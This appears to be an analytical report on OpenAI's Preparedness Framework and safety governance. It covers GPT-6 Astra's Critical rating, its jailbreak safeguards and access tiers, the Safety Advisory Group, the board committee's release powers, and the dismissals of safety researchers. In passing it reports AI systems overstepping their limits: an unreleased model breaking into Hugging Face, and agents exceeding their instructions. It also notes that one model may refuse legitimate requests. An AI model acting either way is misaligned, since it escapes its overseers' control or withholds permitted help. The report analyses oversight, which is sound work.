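| 1 September | What the safeguards must achieve: "robustly prevent" malicious users from making the most serious attacks, and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model |
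| 3 September | A summary of the Safeguards Report, with test results |

The controls that mattered most for development came first, which supports OpenAI's defense. But on 18 August OpenAI was still defining some of them, and it did not describe any of these lists as the Critical standard. It may have had a complete standard internally, but judging by what it published, it had the beginnings of one on 7 August and something close to a full one on 1 September, four days after it restarted the large training run.

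A complete halt might not have been the safest choice. The 2023 framework let OpenAI continue work that made a dangerous model safer, but the 2025 text has no such exception. Taken literally, it could have stopped OpenAI from training Astra to resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's partial pause served the purpose of the rule fairly well, but I don't think "halt further development" is a fair description of it. If OpenAI wants to be free to continue some work on a Critical model, it should specify that work in the framework.

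#### The missing update

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. The April 2025 version was still in force when OpenAI warned about Astra, rated the model Critical and released it. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does not count as an update, because OpenAI left the Preparedness Framework in place beside it.

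This was not strictly a breach, because an expectation is weaker than a promise. But the update was needed, because the framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards, ways to test them and security controls for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI therefore had to work out what Critical required while it was developing a model that might already be Critical, and with a release waiting. Setting a demanding standard would have been easier a year earlier, when no particular product depended on it.

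On 18 August, OpenAI promised a revision but gave no publication date. By early December, three months after Astra's release, it had not published one.

#### How OpenAI and its critics see it

OpenAI presents the episode as the framework working as intended. It compared its response to June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards as its models approached High in biology, and said it was "applying the same principle". It later said that the new security rules had caused great cost and delays to its research, and that more capable models also require "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient".

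The delays are good evidence that the framework, or at least the thinking behind it, affected what OpenAI did, because OpenAI could have looked careful without holding back its largest training run. But the comparison with biology makes OpenAI look better prepared than it was. In June 2025, it had not yet reached the threshold and was already testing its safeguards on a less capable model. In August 2026, it had a possibly Critical model and was still moving its research to systems secure enough for that model.

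In a more skeptical article, Constantin stresses that OpenAI was rewriting the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and that it required monitoring only after a model it was not monitoring had broken into another company. The rewrite came in the same summer as disputed reports about the future of the Preparedness team.

The 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* anticipated part of the problem. It praised the new version for taking misalignment inside the company seriously, but called its proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", since it sets no required level of certainty. Astra's release supports this criticism. OpenAI did a great deal of work on the safeguards, but the framework had no standard that OpenAI or anyone else could have used to tell if that work was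 insufficient.

### Who gets the strongest hacking abilities

OpenAI relies heavily on controlling who can use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. The public version can help with much ordinary defensive work, but it refuses or blocks most requests to build an attack. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI then planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted defenders.

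With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved building a simple working attack, which defenders sometimes need to show that a flaw is real and worth fixing. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorized attacks that test an organization's own defenses, its rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a more advanced hacking test that OpenAI had introduced with an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

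These figures suggest that the ordinary safeguards hold back most of Astra's offensive ability, at least from users who don't try to get around them. The safeguards also give attackers a reason to steal a trusted account instead of looking for a jailbreak. OpenAI included stolen accounts in its threat model. It requires individuals to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue, and it continues to monitor them.

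OpenAI did not extend all of Astra's safeguards to its smaller models. When it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, it rated both High in cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. On the cyber jailbreak test, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of requests, Luna 87.5% and Astra 91.5%. Luna's score may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, still under the April 2025 framework.

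## Who assesses the risks inside OpenAI?

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses every model the framework covers and recommends what to do about it, but it can't block a release. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may decide without hearing from the group. The SAG depends on the staff who run the tests. The Preparedness team, set up to do this work, had no head for most of 2025.

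### What the SAG can do

Besides reviewing the evidence on each model, the SAG approves the threat models under the 2025 framework. It also oversees the company's compliance with the policy, together with the head of the safety organization, and can ask for an outside expert's opinion.

Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also chooses the chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate. The framework doesn't set a minimum size, reserve a place for anyone from outside the company, or exclude people whose main job is to launch products.

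The chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG", so the group doesn't need a majority to make a recommendation. If six of seven members wanted to delay a model and the chair did not, the SAG could still recommend release.

OpenAI says the short terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives. They also leave a cautious member with little protection, because Leadership can choose someone else the following year. Most people who advise a chief executive are in the same position, but this group has to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk of mass death, and the framework sets no numerical threshold that a member could cite when arguing that they don't.

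Leadership's duties include "accepting any residual risks". If the Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards insufficient, Leadership could still call them sufficient and release the model without openly breaking the framework's rule on deployment.

### Why the SAG can't "filibuster"

Both versions of the framework state that Leadership can make decisions without the participation of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so that the group cannot "filibuster", a US Senate term for preventing a vote by prolonging the debate.

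Leadership can already reject the SAG's advice, so the clause mainly affects timing. Suppose the SAG asks for a two-month laboratory study when a launch is due in two weeks. The clause lets Leadership go ahead before the study is finished. Otherwise, the SAG could argue that the launch has to wait for its recommendation.

The clause lets the chief executive act alone to release a model as well as to withdraw or restrict one. There is a reasonable case for this in an emergency, but only for withdrawing or restricting a model. If a released model turned out to be helping someone make a weapon, nobody would want to wait for a committee before switching it off. Even then, the SAG could act quickly, because the framework has a fast track for urgent cases.

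The clause also fits awkwardly with the SAG's duty to review every covered model. Leadership could send the group a Capabilities Report and decide before the group replied. OpenAI must publish its reasons for a major release, but the framework does not specifically require it to disclose that the SAG took no part.

### How its mandate changed

In 2023, the SAG mainly responded to cases that the Preparedness team brought to it. In 2025, OpenAI gave it more responsibility for the framework as a whole but did not increase its power over the final decision.

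| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By Leadership, in consultation with the board | By Leadership |
| Source of its evidence | A monthly report from the Preparedness team, plus urgent cases | Reports on each covered model, by authors the framework does not name |
| Threat models | No specific duty to approve them | Reviews and approves them |
| Who else sees its cases | The board and the Preparedness team automatically receive a copy | The board's safety committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
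| What other staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, on request |
| Outside checks | Sets how often independent auditors check the scorecard tests and safeguards | May seek independent expert opinion |
| Emergency practice | Calls for safety drills, at least yearly as a recommended minimum | No drills required |

Consulting the board on appointments was a weak check, since OpenAI described it as common for important roles. It probably matters more that the board no longer automatically receives a copy of every case, because members now have to suspect something and ask before they can notice a disagreement.

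The monthly report was also useful because it didn't depend on a launch. The team was supposed to include forecasts and early warnings, which gave the SAG a regular occasion to discuss a danger before any product was awaiting release. In 2025, OpenAI kept the requirement to make longer-term recommendations for upcoming models, but without a schedule.

OpenAI replaced the drills with continuous attacks on its own safeguards. Those attacks can reveal a weak filter, but they don't give managers practice making decisions under commercial pressure, which was one of the drills' stated purposes.

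Under both versions, the SAG should make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still dealing with the risk. A sentence in the 2023 version described a pause in deployment or development as a last resort that might be necessary. OpenAI left that sentence out of the 2025 version.

### Who sits on it, and what it has decided

Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, was chairing the SAG in April 2025 and had led it for about two months. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed her role to the newsletter Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) and described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgments about which safeguards were necessary. OpenAI had just restructured its safety organization to bring all of this governance under the SAG.

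The 2025 framework, published the same day, does not name Agarwal or anyone else in the group. If the one-year terms applied from when she took over, her first term ended around February 2026, about when OpenAI released its first High model in cybersecurity. There appears to be no public record of whether she stayed on or who chaired the SAG when it considered GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI has published a few of the group's conclusions in system cards and model cards. The SAG declined to treat safeguards as a reason to lower the ratings of o1 and other early reasoning models, found that gpt-oss-120b was below High, and made a recommendation on Astra before Leadership approved its launch.

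These cases show that the SAG takes part in important decisions, but none is known to have involved a disagreement with Leadership. Leadership may always have followed the SAG's advice, the SAG may have avoided giving advice Leadership would reject, or they may have disagreed in private. OpenAI does not have to publish the SAG's recommendation, only its own reasons for the decision.

OpenAI's staff are better placed to find out, because an employee can ask for a summary of the recommendation and compare it with what the company did, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. This check is useful if people know about it and feel safe using it. One former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had done it. The former employee was describing the period before the 2025 framework,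 so the right to a summary may have helped since.

### Who has led the Preparedness team

| Period | Who was in charge |
|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| From March 2025 until an appointment in 2026 | No dedicated head |
| From the first half of 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro |
| August 2026 | Separate leaders for each Tracked Category, reporting to Saachi Jain |

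KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* reported in December 2023 that Madry was on leave from his professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to lead the team. OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that the move was particularly alarming because Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI who was "empowered at all". This is one person's opinion, but it suggests the team's influence depended heavily on who led it.

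Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Lilian Weng, then a senior safety executive, also oversaw preparedness after Madry. Weng left the company in November 2024.

Candela gave up the job around late March 2025 and became what he called an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He announced this on LinkedIn about three weeks later, the day before OpenAI published the new framework. OpenAI said he had worked closely on the framework and would probably still have some part in preparedness. It also said the work was now spread across several teams, including those working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

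OpenAI then had no head of preparedness during a period when it gave its first High ratings in biology, to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and published gpt-oss. The preparedness work continued, since OpenAI published extensive tests of all these models. The SAG was also there to bring the evidence together, and its chair may have done much of the job of a head of preparedness.

Even so, by late December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness, at a base salary of more than $500,000 plus equity. SiliconANGLE lists the duties as developing threat models, running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or restrictions. These duties overlap with those of the SAG, which approves the threat models and judges the safeguards. The framework doesn't mention a head of preparedness, so it doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree.

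OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro for the job from a safety role at Anthropic, its main competitor. techyes' *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic* (2026) quotes him warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and saying there was little time to prepare.

### The reorganization of July 2026

In July, shortly after the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company. Under the new arrangement, first reported by Wired and described in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. OpenAI still had a head of preparedness at that point.

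Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the aim was to integrate safety work with frontier model development and give it an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. His other reason, quoted in Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*, was that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

This is sensible because a safety team that works alongside the developers can change how they train a model, while one that sees it only when it is nearly finished can do little except object. The disadvantage is that the staff who assess a model become closer to the people who want to release it. An independent SAG could make up for this, but the SAG is also an internal group, appointed by the person who makes the final decision.

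### Did OpenAI disband the team?

On 17 August 2026, ten days after OpenAI's first warning about Astra, Constantin summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The report said OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, as part of streamlining before going public. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

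OpenAI replied the next day that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, added OpenAI's reply and admitted it should have asked for comment first.

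Both sides say that different senior people are responsible for different dangers, but they disagree about whether these people still form a team. OpenAI's quoted reply names Jain as the person they report to and does not mention Scandinaro, so it is unclear from the reply whether he still ran his own group.

Constantin's stronger criticism was that no single team now had a view of all the risks. This matters because some dangers span more than one category. For example, a model that is good at hacking could get around the controls meant to stop it from helping with a biological weapon, and specialists in either subject might miss the combination. Jain and the SAG are supposed to look across all three areas. It is hard to judge from outside whether they do this as well as a dedicated team would. That depends partly on how much time the SAG's members have for work that may not be their main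 job.

The arrangement was also less new than the report made it seem, because OpenAI had said in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams. OpenAI's closures of other safety groups were clearer. The Next Web lists the AGI Readiness team, which ended when its leader resigned in October 2024, and the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months.

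The 2023 framework assigned the Preparedness team a long list of duties, including the monthly report and the search for unknown dangers, so disbanding the team would have left nobody to carry them out. The 2025 framework doesn't assign any duties to the team by name, so OpenAI could reorganize or close it without breaking the policy.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI confirmed the departures that day. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson saying they had acted "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to the company's work.

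Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that all three had been involved in investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had also brought in METR, the nonprofit that had earlier reviewed its tests of gpt-oss, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

The researchers replied in an open letter on 8 October, denying that they had mishandled information. They addressed it to the SAG, the board's Safety and Security Committee and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors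 in.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives more of the researchers' case. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

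OpenAI rejected this on 9 October. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

#### What can be concluded from them

The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed the three, and both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have broken a confidentiality rule in his messages to METR, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more harshly because the messages were awkward for the company. Finding out would require the messages, the rule and information on how OpenAI had treated other employees who did something similar. OpenAI is best placed to provide these, but its statement included none of them.

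OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such information, because details of how a model broke into another company could help someone repeat the attack. But OpenAI had invited METR in, and an investigator needs facts that the company would not want to publish. This makes it more important for staff to know exactly what they may share. "Clear policies" are not much help to outsiders, or perhaps to nervous colleagues, if nobody explains which one was broken.

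The claim that staff are now afraid is plausible but hard to confirm. It comes from three people who had already left and have an obvious stake in the dispute. But even a justified dismissal can discourage others. Employees who talk to outside evaluators as part of their job now know that doing it the wrong way can get them fired. They can't tell from OpenAI's statement what the wrong way was, so the safest course is to say less.

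The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board learn about a model mostly from what staff write down, and the 2025 framework also relies on outside evaluators for some of its more demanding tests. If researchers become reluctant to report an awkward result or to answer an evaluator's question fully, the reports will look more reassuring than they should, even if OpenAI follows every rule in the framework.

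Anyone at OpenAI can raise concerns about possible violations of the framework, or about how the company is carrying it out, through a separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI commits to tracking and appropriately investigating these reports, and to taking corrective action if it finds they are correct.

The October dismissals don't show that OpenAI broke this promise, which covers concerns that employees raise through the company's own procedure. The public dispute is about what three researchers shared with people outside the company. By OpenAI's account, the promise didn't apply. But if Balesni's account is right, OpenAI may have technically kept the promise and still given everyone else a good reason not to rely on it.

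It is also hard to know how well the procedure works in ordinary cases, because the framework does not require OpenAI to publish how many concerns employees raise, how many it finds justified or what it changes as a result.

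## What has the board done to oversee these decisions?

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions under the framework, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release that the framework would allow. Neither is publicly known to have done so. The committee has reviewed some important safety decisions, but it keeps its proceedings confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed any of them.

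### What the two frameworks let the board do

In 2023, OpenAI gave oversight to the whole board. Besides receiving documents automatically, directors could review a decision, demand more information from Leadership, request an outside audit, and reverse the decision or order a different course of action.

In 2025, OpenAI kept the main sentence about these powers and added the SSC to it. The vague promise of "visibility" was already in the 2023 version, so it doesn't indicate weaker oversight. The 2025 version dropped the documents that had been provided automatically and the Preparedness team's monthly report.

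The monthly report probably mattered more, because the people who ran the tests sent it straight to the directors. OpenAI has said that its leadership briefs the SSC on major releases. Those briefings come from the people whose decisions the committee is supposed to check, though they may still be thorough.

The 2025 framework still includes the power to reverse a decision, but the sentence granting it names the board, not the SSC. Taken literally, that wording means SSC members who thought a release was unsafe would have to persuade the other directors to stop it.

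### How the committee became independent

The board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, when the company had just begun training its next frontier model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

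The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and recommended, among other things, that it become independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the new chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman left the committee, and Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that its powers would grow.

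The main new power was to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. OpenAI wrote that the SSC would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could order a delay by itself. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described this power as the committee's own. Two months later, the new Preparedness Framework mentioned only the board's power to reverse decisions.

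OpenAI also said in September 2024 that the SSC would approve an integrated safety framework with clear criteria for launching models. OpenAI didn't necessarily mean the Preparedness Framework. If it did, the 2025 version gave the committee less authority than OpenAI had described, because Leadership approves changes to the framework.

### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024, it proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, examined the plan because they supervise charities. OpenAI revised the plan, and the attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

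Since 28 October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors normally have to balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares. It also holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

OpenAI therefore has two boards, and the safety commitments mostly concern the relationship between them. The table draws on the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

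| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Place of the SSC | It belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. |
| Chair | The chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board. Kolter was the first. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors receive. |
| Power over releases | The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the risk thresholds would permit it. |
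| Approval | A contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. |
| What directors may weigh | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. |
| Later changes | OpenAI must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. |

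#### Stopping a release the framework allows

The SSC's power over releases goes well beyond the framework. For example, it could have stopped the release of gpt-oss if it thought OpenAI had left too little room for error in rating the model below High. It could also stop a model because of a danger that OpenAI no longer tracks, such as persuasion.

The committee's powers before a release are less clear. It oversees the company's processes for developing models, and pausing a training run could count as a safety measure, but halting a release is the only drastic step that either agreement mentions. This uncertainty matters for a Critical model, which can be dangerous during development. The model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was unreleased, so a power limited to releases would not have covered it.

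The approval right is also hard to interpret. It has to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and the agreement with California refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 for the committee's authorities. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the resolution was not public. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether each major release needs the committee's consent or whether the company may go ahead unless the committee objects. Under the second arrangement, a release that a busy committee never examined would go out anyway.

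#### What "only the mission" rules out

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. Under the agreements, a director may not oppose a delay on the grounds that it would cost shareholders money, even a billion dollars. This rule is much stricter than the usual one for a public benefit corporation, and it applies to both the company's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

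However, a director could argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful competitor take the lead. The rules would allow this argument because the company must follow the OpenAI Charter, which includes technical leadership among its principles. The argument would often support the same decision as the financial one. The rule should still help when money is the only reason to hurry.

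#### Which board decides in 2026

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which covers legal compliance, confirms that the SSC sits under the Foundation's board. OpenAI presents material changes to that document to the SSC and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the European Union. The Irish directors are responsible for overseeing the most serious risks for EU purposes. OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen if they and the SSC disagreed about a model.

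OpenAI refers readers to the April 2025 Preparedness Framework for the details of release decisions. The framework predates the restructuring and mentions a single "OpenAI Board of Directors". OpenAI has not updated the wording, but the phrase most naturally refers to the Foundation's board, because the SSC is one of that board's committees.

### Has the board ever stopped or changed a release?

The public record contains two reviews by the SSC and no known intervention:

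| Decision | What is known about the board's part |
|---|---|
| Release of o1-preview, September 2024 | The SSC reviewed the launch criteria and the test results. The board also reviewed the safety assessment. |
| Plan for models that reach High in biology, June 2025 | The SSC reviewed OpenAI's approach. |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No intervention is known. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and Leadership approved the release. |
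| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI attributed the delay to its researchers' concerns. |

The o1 review is weak evidence of independent oversight. OpenAI released o1-preview four days before it announced the new committee, so if the review came before the launch, the SSC probably still included Altman and could only advise. The 2025 review is better evidence, because the committee saw the plan before OpenAI had rated any model High and while OpenAI could still change the plan.

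Fortune (2025) quotes Kolter as saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He also said that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. On his account, the restructuring mainly made those powers harder to take away.

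OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It announced the delay on 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the new version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions.

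Beaumont's report doesn't mention the board. The SSC may have pressed for the delay in private, or managers may have decided on it before the committee had to act. Either way, the episode is better evidence about OpenAI's safety staff than about its directors.

### Is the committee a real check?

One reason to think so is that a veto can work without anyone using it. Managers who expect hard questions from the SSC have an incentive to fix problems before they present a model. If they do, the committee will rarely need to stop anything, and its public record will look much like that of a committee that approves everything.

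The agreement with California also gives the committee's powers legal support. It can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes. Not For Private Gain, which still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission, called the approval right the most important improvement on the original plan. It argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the SSC let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

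The campaign had several doubts about whether the committee would use its powers well. In November 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company, including the other three members of the SSC. On safety questions they have the same duty in both roles, so in principle the roles should not conflict. But a launch date is also a commercial question, and directors who review the company's sales forecasts may find it hard to set them aside when judging whether a launch is safe.

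OpenAI agreed to two measures against this. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. OpenAI also had one year from the restructuring to ensure that at least one Foundation director besides Kolter was not on the company's board. But that director need not join the SSC, so the company's directors could still outnumber Kolter on it three to one.

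The Foundation's own finances may also encourage haste. It will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC's decisions on releases. The rule against weighing shareholders' interests should cover the Foundation too, since it is a shareholder. But directors might still reason that a richer foundation could do more good.

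Not For Private Gain makes the most practical objection, that it is unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee thousands of employees working on a fast-changing technology. It asked OpenAI to give the SSC full-time staff and expert consultants, so that the committee would be more than "a rubber stamp". With Astra, for example, the SSC's four members would have had to judge evidence on browser attacks, internal monitoring and jailbreaks in the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning and the release, probably with OpenAI's own staff as their main source.

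Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, goes further and calls the nonprofit's control "illusory", because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The committee's confidentiality would hide most such cases, which weakens his argument. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, a month before OpenAI published the first framework, but he returned within days. That dispute was about the chief executive rather than a particular model, but it may have made later directors more reluctant to confront him.

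OpenAI could answer part of Weissman's criticism without revealing anything sensitive by publishing how many releases the SSC reviewed each year and how many it delayed or changed. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time of each important decision, showing that the committee considered only the mission. Those records could stay confidential and still let someone outside OpenAI check the committee's work. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) still says that the SSC "supposedly" has its approval right.

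## Did OpenAI do and publish what it promised?

OpenAI made seven procedural promises in 2023. Judging by public evidence, it more or less kept one and largely failed to keep another. Outsiders can't check the other five, because the framework didn't require OpenAI to publish evidence that it kept them. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI published some system cards late and released one model without a card, but by autumn 2026 it was publishing cards even for small updates.

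### The promises of 2023

The table covers the period from December 2023, when OpenAI (2023) adopted these promises, to April 2025, when it replaced them. "Unknowable" means no public evidence settles the question.

| Promise in 2023 | Public evidence | Verdict | In the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a frequently updated scorecard | Ratings in the system cards for new models | Kept, at the pace of releases | Replaced by an internal Capabilities Report for each covered model |
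| Test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Some results from unfinished models, but no figures for effective compute | Unknowable | Dropped; a planned release or a forecast now triggers the tests |
| Test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse | A reported case with GPT-4o, none for o1 or o3-mini | Largely broken | Narrowed |
| Send a monthly report to the SAG, Leadership and the board | None | Unknowable | Dropped |
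| Have independent auditors check the tests and safeguards | Outsiders ran tests of their own, but no audit is public | Unknowable | Outside tests and opinions are optional |
| Hold safety drills, yearly as a recommended minimum | None | Unknowable | "Deprioritized" |
| Rotate the SAG's membership yearly | A new chair by early 2025, but no list of members | Unknowable | Kept, as one-year terms that Leadership can renew |

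The verdict on the scorecard is slightly too favorable to OpenAI. OpenAI published no rating until it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after it adopted the framework. It had also said that observed real-world misuse would inform the scorecard, which suggests that a rating could change after a model's release. OpenAI is not known to have changed any rating in this way.

Some of the other promises were so flexible that even a leaked document might not prove that OpenAI broke them. The SAG's chair, Leadership or the board could each change how often the monthly report was due, so a quarterly report could have complied. The SAG also decided how often the audits took place.

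The 2023 framework defined an audit more precisely, requiring the auditor to reproduce OpenAI's findings or review its methods. METR's work on o1 mostly doesn't fit this definition, because METR ran its own tests instead of checking OpenAI's. The closest match is the outside review of the gpt-oss tests in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI had dropped the requirement.

The promise to hold drills was in force for 16 months, so the SAG should have called for at least one. Any drill should have left a record, even if only inside the company. In the 2025 change log, OpenAI doesn't say whether it had ever held one.

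### The narrowing of fine-tuned tests

In 2023 OpenAI said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as its ordinary models. It tested o1-preview and o1 without their safety training, which is a weaker test because it shows what a model will do when it doesn't refuse, but not what a determined attacker could train it to do.

OpenAI had reported fine-tuning GPT-4o for a biological task, but had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after similar training. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in the Financial Times on 11 April 2025 that the public deserved to know if OpenAI wasn't following through on its commitment to such testing. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for methods like fine-tuning. It said its reports were open about its own methods, which it was confident were the best it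 could manage.

Four days later, OpenAI published the new framework, in which the methods depend on how much access attackers are likely to have (for example, "doing finetuning if the weights will be released"). Adler then complained on X that OpenAI was quietly reducing its safety commitments, because OpenAI's list of changes omitted this one.

The complaint about the list is correct. One entry, on how OpenAI brings out a model's abilities, describes the new text as "more detail" but leaves out that an earlier promise had become narrower, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to notice.

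The narrower rule is easier to defend. Someone who can only talk to ChatGPT can't retrain it, so testing a heavily retrained version would overstate what that person could do. But a thief who stole the weights could retrain the model, and OpenAI lets some customers fine-tune its models through the API. The framework partly covers those customers, because enabling fine-tuning can bring a model back into scope. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't otherwise show in a test, so testing a fine-tuned version is useful whoever the attacker is.

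OpenAI followed the narrower rule with gpt-oss, which it fine-tuned for biology and hacking before releasing the weights.

### How long the tests took

Neither version of the framework sets a minimum time for testing, so OpenAI could rush its tests without breaking a written promise. The results would be less reliable, though.

The first dispute was about GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the Preparedness tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. The Post cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and had basically failed at the process.

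OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that this was not the best way to do it and said that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

These accounts are compatible. A team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result.

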